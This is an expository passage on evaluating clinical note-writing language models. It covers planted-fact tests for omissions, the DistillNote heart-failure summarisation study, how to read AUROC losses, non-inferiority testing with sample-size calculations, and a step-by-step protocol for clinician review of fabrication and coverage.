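Planted facts are well suited to detecting rare but dangerous omissions, which barely affect average coverage. But the test needs many planted facts. If a model records all of 100 planted allergies, its true omission rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

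The models still need to be tested on real consultations, because a model can keep its coverage on invented conversations and lose it on real ones. According to Apartsin and Aperstein, most studies of models trained on invented clinical conversations also test them on invented ones. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a paper on models that answer factual questions from memory, reports a similar loss with an earlier method of teaching models when to decline. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the method often kept its high precision, but its recall fell sharply.

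### Whether the text is still useful

A developer can test whether the shorter text still works for a clinical purpose instead of checking facts one by one. Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) did this in *DistillNote* with 64,734 hospital admission notes. They had language models summarise each note at three lengths, then trained models to recognise heart failure from either the full notes or the summaries. They measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with heart failure than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

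The best model reached an AUROC of 0.92 with the shortest summaries and 0.94 with the full notes. The abstract describes these summaries as about 20 times smaller, but the study's own tables give an average of 87 words against 412, which is about five times shorter. (The 20 may come from another figure in the tables, 19.8, which is the percentage cut in length divided by the percentage loss in AUROC.)

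Oss Boll and colleagues say that the shortest summaries retained 97% of the full notes' performance. That figure understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Averaged over the three models they trained, AUROC fell from 0.938 with the full notes to 0.900 with the shortest summaries. The part above chance fell from 0.438 to 0.400, a loss of 9%.

The loss of information could be larger still. Heart failure leaves many traces in an admission note, such as breathlessness, swollen legs, water tablets and an earlier diagnosis. Suppose a note has $k$ independent clues of equal strength and that the models' scores follow bell curves. Then

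$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{k/2}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the strength of one clue and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this simplified model, a fall from 0.938 to 0.900 means that 31% of the clues have gone. The curve is flat near the top, so a classifier with plenty of clues can lose many of them before its AUROC drops much.

Facts with no bearing on heart failure don't affect the AUROC, so a summariser could delete every penicillin allergy and get the same score. The classifiers also trained on the summaries, so they could learn to rely on whatever clues survived, which a doctor reading one summary can't do. Finer tasks are more sensitive to missing facts. The rephrased hospital notes predicted deaths about as well as the originals but were worse for detailed diagnosis codes.

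For consultation notes, a set of narrow questions would be better than one broad prediction. Before any model writes a note, a clinician could use the transcript to write questions such as which drug the patient must avoid, what dose she takes now, and when she should come back. A second clinician would then answer them using only the note.

### Showing that coverage has not fallen

Oss Boll and colleagues also had two clinicians compare summaries without knowing how the models had produced them. For relevance, the clinicians preferred the longest summaries, which averaged 262 words, to the shortest in 9 of 12 comparisons. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146), but 12 comparisons are too few to show that the short summaries were as good. Only a split of at least 10 to 2 would be significant. Even if clinicians truly preferred the longer summary three times out of four,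 the result would not be significant about 60% of the time.

The same mistake is easy to make with coverage. A developer might test 20 consultations, find a four-point drop that isn't statistically significant, and report that training did not reduce coverage. In a small enough study, the drop would almost never be significant, however much the model had learned to leave out.

A non-inferiority test assumes that training has reduced coverage too much unless there is evidence otherwise. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss of coverage. The trained model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in coverage lies above minus the margin, which corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 2.5%.

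Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the change in coverage from one consultation to the next has a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of passing when coverage has not changed at all, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 10}{3}\right)^2 \approx 88$$

consultations. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. These examples use the same standard deviation:

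| Consultations | Average change | 95% interval | Significant drop | Passes with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.0 | −8.7 to +0.7 | no | no |
| 88 | −1.5 | −3.6 to +0.6 | no | no |
| 88 | −0.5 | −2.6 to +1.6 | no | yes |
| 400 | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | yes | yes |

The first two studies are inconclusive, although a careless writer would report that neither found a drop. The last study found a real drop, but it was smaller than the maximum the developer had decided to accept.

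The required number of consultations depends heavily on the assumptions. It becomes 197 with any one of these changes: a true loss of 1 point instead of zero, a margin of 2 points, or a standard deviation of 15. A small pilot study can supply the standard deviation, but clinicians should choose the margin. With 20 relevant facts per consultation, a loss of 3 points means losing three facts in every five notes.

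A test is worthless if it allows too large a loss. Alyosify and colleagues tested a method that only stopped answers early, and it passed because they had allowed losses of 0.15 to 0.20 on a similarity score. About half of the test answers were also too short for the method to change, which diluted the average loss. The score fell by 0.10 to 0.18 in the answers it did shorten. For a stricter later test, they decided beforehand to say that the improved ELIDE "rarely harms" only if the upper confidence limit for harmful deletions was at most 10%. The limit was 13.7% over both sets of new prompts, so they did not make the claim.

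### A protocol for a clinical note model

A developer who has trained a note-writing model to fabricate less could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 120 real consultations that played no part in training, from at least two kinds of clinic, and 100 invented ones with planted facts.
2. Have two clinicians list the relevant facts in each transcript and grade their severity before any model writes a note. Fix the margin and the review instructions at the same time.
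3. Have the original and trained models write a note for each consultation, with the same prompt and settings. Make the matched-deletion version of the original model's note.
4. Put the three notes in the same format and remove anything that identifies the model. A program can join the remaining claims of the shortened note into sentences, but someone must check that it added nothing.
5. Give all three notes for a consultation to the same clinician, in random order and on different days, so that differences between strict and lenient reviewers cancel out.
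6. Have the clinician mark every fabrication, every contradiction and every listed fact that is missing. Run a held-out checker as well, but let the clinicians' counts decide.
7. Record words, claims, copied words, refusals and empty sections for each note.

The main analysis uses the real consultations. The trained model should have significantly fewer fabrications than the original model, and its coverage should pass the non-inferiority test. Requiring both results reduces the risk of a false success, but it also reduces the chance of detecting a real one. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 64%. Raising the chance for each test to 90% raises the chance of passing both to 81%, but the coverage test then needs 117 consultations instead of 88. The number of consultations needed for the fabrication test depends on how much fabrications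 vary between notes, which the pilot study should also measure.

A model that passes both tests is acceptable on average, but critical facts need their own rule, because a model could pass with a loss of one point made up entirely of missed allergies. The developer might require the trained model to record every planted allergy that the original model recorded, and have a clinician review every critical fact that disappeared from the real notes.

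Comparing the trained model's notes with the matched-deletion notes then shows how the model improved. If the trained model's notes contain fewer fabrications and more of the listed facts, training has taught it something that deletion can't provide. If the two sets are about equal, training has only changed how much the model leaves out. That can happen even when the model passes the main tests, for example if the original model's least certain claims were nearly all fabrications. The notes would still be better for the doctor, but a simple filter that removed those claims would have worked as well.

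Consultations with the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so 120 consultations from three doctors contain less information than 120 from sixty, and the confidence intervals have to allow for this. The tests also apply to only one trained model. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a model that omits other things, so a claim about the training method needs several runs.
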